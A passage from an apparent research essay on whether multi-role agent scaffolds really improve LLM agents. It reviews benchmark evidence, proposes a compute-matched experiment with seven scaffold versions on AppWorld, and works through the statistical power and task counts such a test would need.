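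Large benchmarks show similar effects. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models with a simple loop and with four popular agent frameworks. On average, the frameworks scored 0.05 percentage points lower than the loop. But on tasks that required asking the user questions, one framework raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7, and both effects appeared in all three runs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of the three alternative scaffolds gave any of the four models a higher success rate than a simple scaffold did.

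### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive test would use one frozen model, such as Qwen3-8B at full precision, with the same sampling settings and context window for every version. Every version would also receive the documentation for any endpoint the agent mentions. Each would have the same limit on input and output tokens per task, summed over all calls. The limit could be the number of tokens the full pipeline uses on training tasks.

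| Version | How it uses the tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | More steps, or a fresh start if it gets stuck |
| Summariser only | Summaries of older history |
| Corrector only | A second call on each draft, without the history |
| All three roles | The full pipeline |
| Generic second call | The same timing and documentation as the corrector, but only a request to check the draft |
| Voting | Several drafts per step, of which the most common runs |
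| Tree search | Alternative steps, with read-only requests to predict their results |

The generic second call borrows an idea from Agarwal and Jain's experiment.

If the full pipeline did no better than the plain agent, its original gain probably came from documentation, tokens or chance. If it beat the plain agent but not voting or search, there would be little reason to prefer roles to other uses of the same computation. If it beat all of them, that would be good evidence that the structure itself helps, and the versions with one role would help show where the gain came from.

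The researchers should develop everything on training tasks and name the main comparison before they start, because with seven versions to compare, some differences could arise by chance. They should run each task at least five times and report average success, success in all five runs, scenario completion and unwanted changes to the databases. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* provides suitable paired tests. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that became consistently solved with the number that stopped being consistently solved. The Wilcoxon test also uses smaller changes, such as a rise from one success to two.

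### How many tasks the experiment needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, two versions tested on separate sets of tasks each need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tasks. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a rise from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from 9 to 15 successes in 168, n is about 800. With only 168 tasks per version, the power is about 25%, so an experiment of that size would miss a real gain of this size three times out of four.

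A paired test, with both versions on the same tasks, usually needs fewer. If d is the share of tasks on which the results differ and Δ is the gain, the number of tasks is about

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − Δ²))² / Δ².

| Change per 168 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 6 gained, none lost | 220 |
| 8 gained, 2 lost | 360 |
| 12 gained, 6 lost | 660 |
| 14 gained, 8 lost | 800 |

The last row roughly matches the case where success with one version is unrelated to success with the other, so pairing gives no advantage. The first row is probably too optimistic, because scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves.

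Repeated runs can replace some of these tasks. Five runs of each of the 168 tasks give 840 attempts per version, enough to detect the same gain on those tasks. But they are weaker evidence of a gain on new tasks, because a scaffold that happens to suit these 168 will do well in every run. If results for the three tasks from one AppWorld scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of tasks doubles.

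The number of tasks needed also depends on how often the plain agent succeeds. If its true success rate is 15%, as in Cao and colleagues' tests, detecting a gain of the same size takes about 1,700 tasks per version without pairing. AppWorld's two test sets together contain only 585 tasks, and Qwen3-8B would probably fail most of the harder set. A test whose results could generalise well would therefore need new scenarios, preferably easy ones, since all of the full-precision gain came from easy tasks.

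Even so, a useful first experiment is feasible. Testing seven versions five times each on 168 tasks takes 5,880 runs, about 2% of the number that Pu and colleagues used to train their AppWorld agent.
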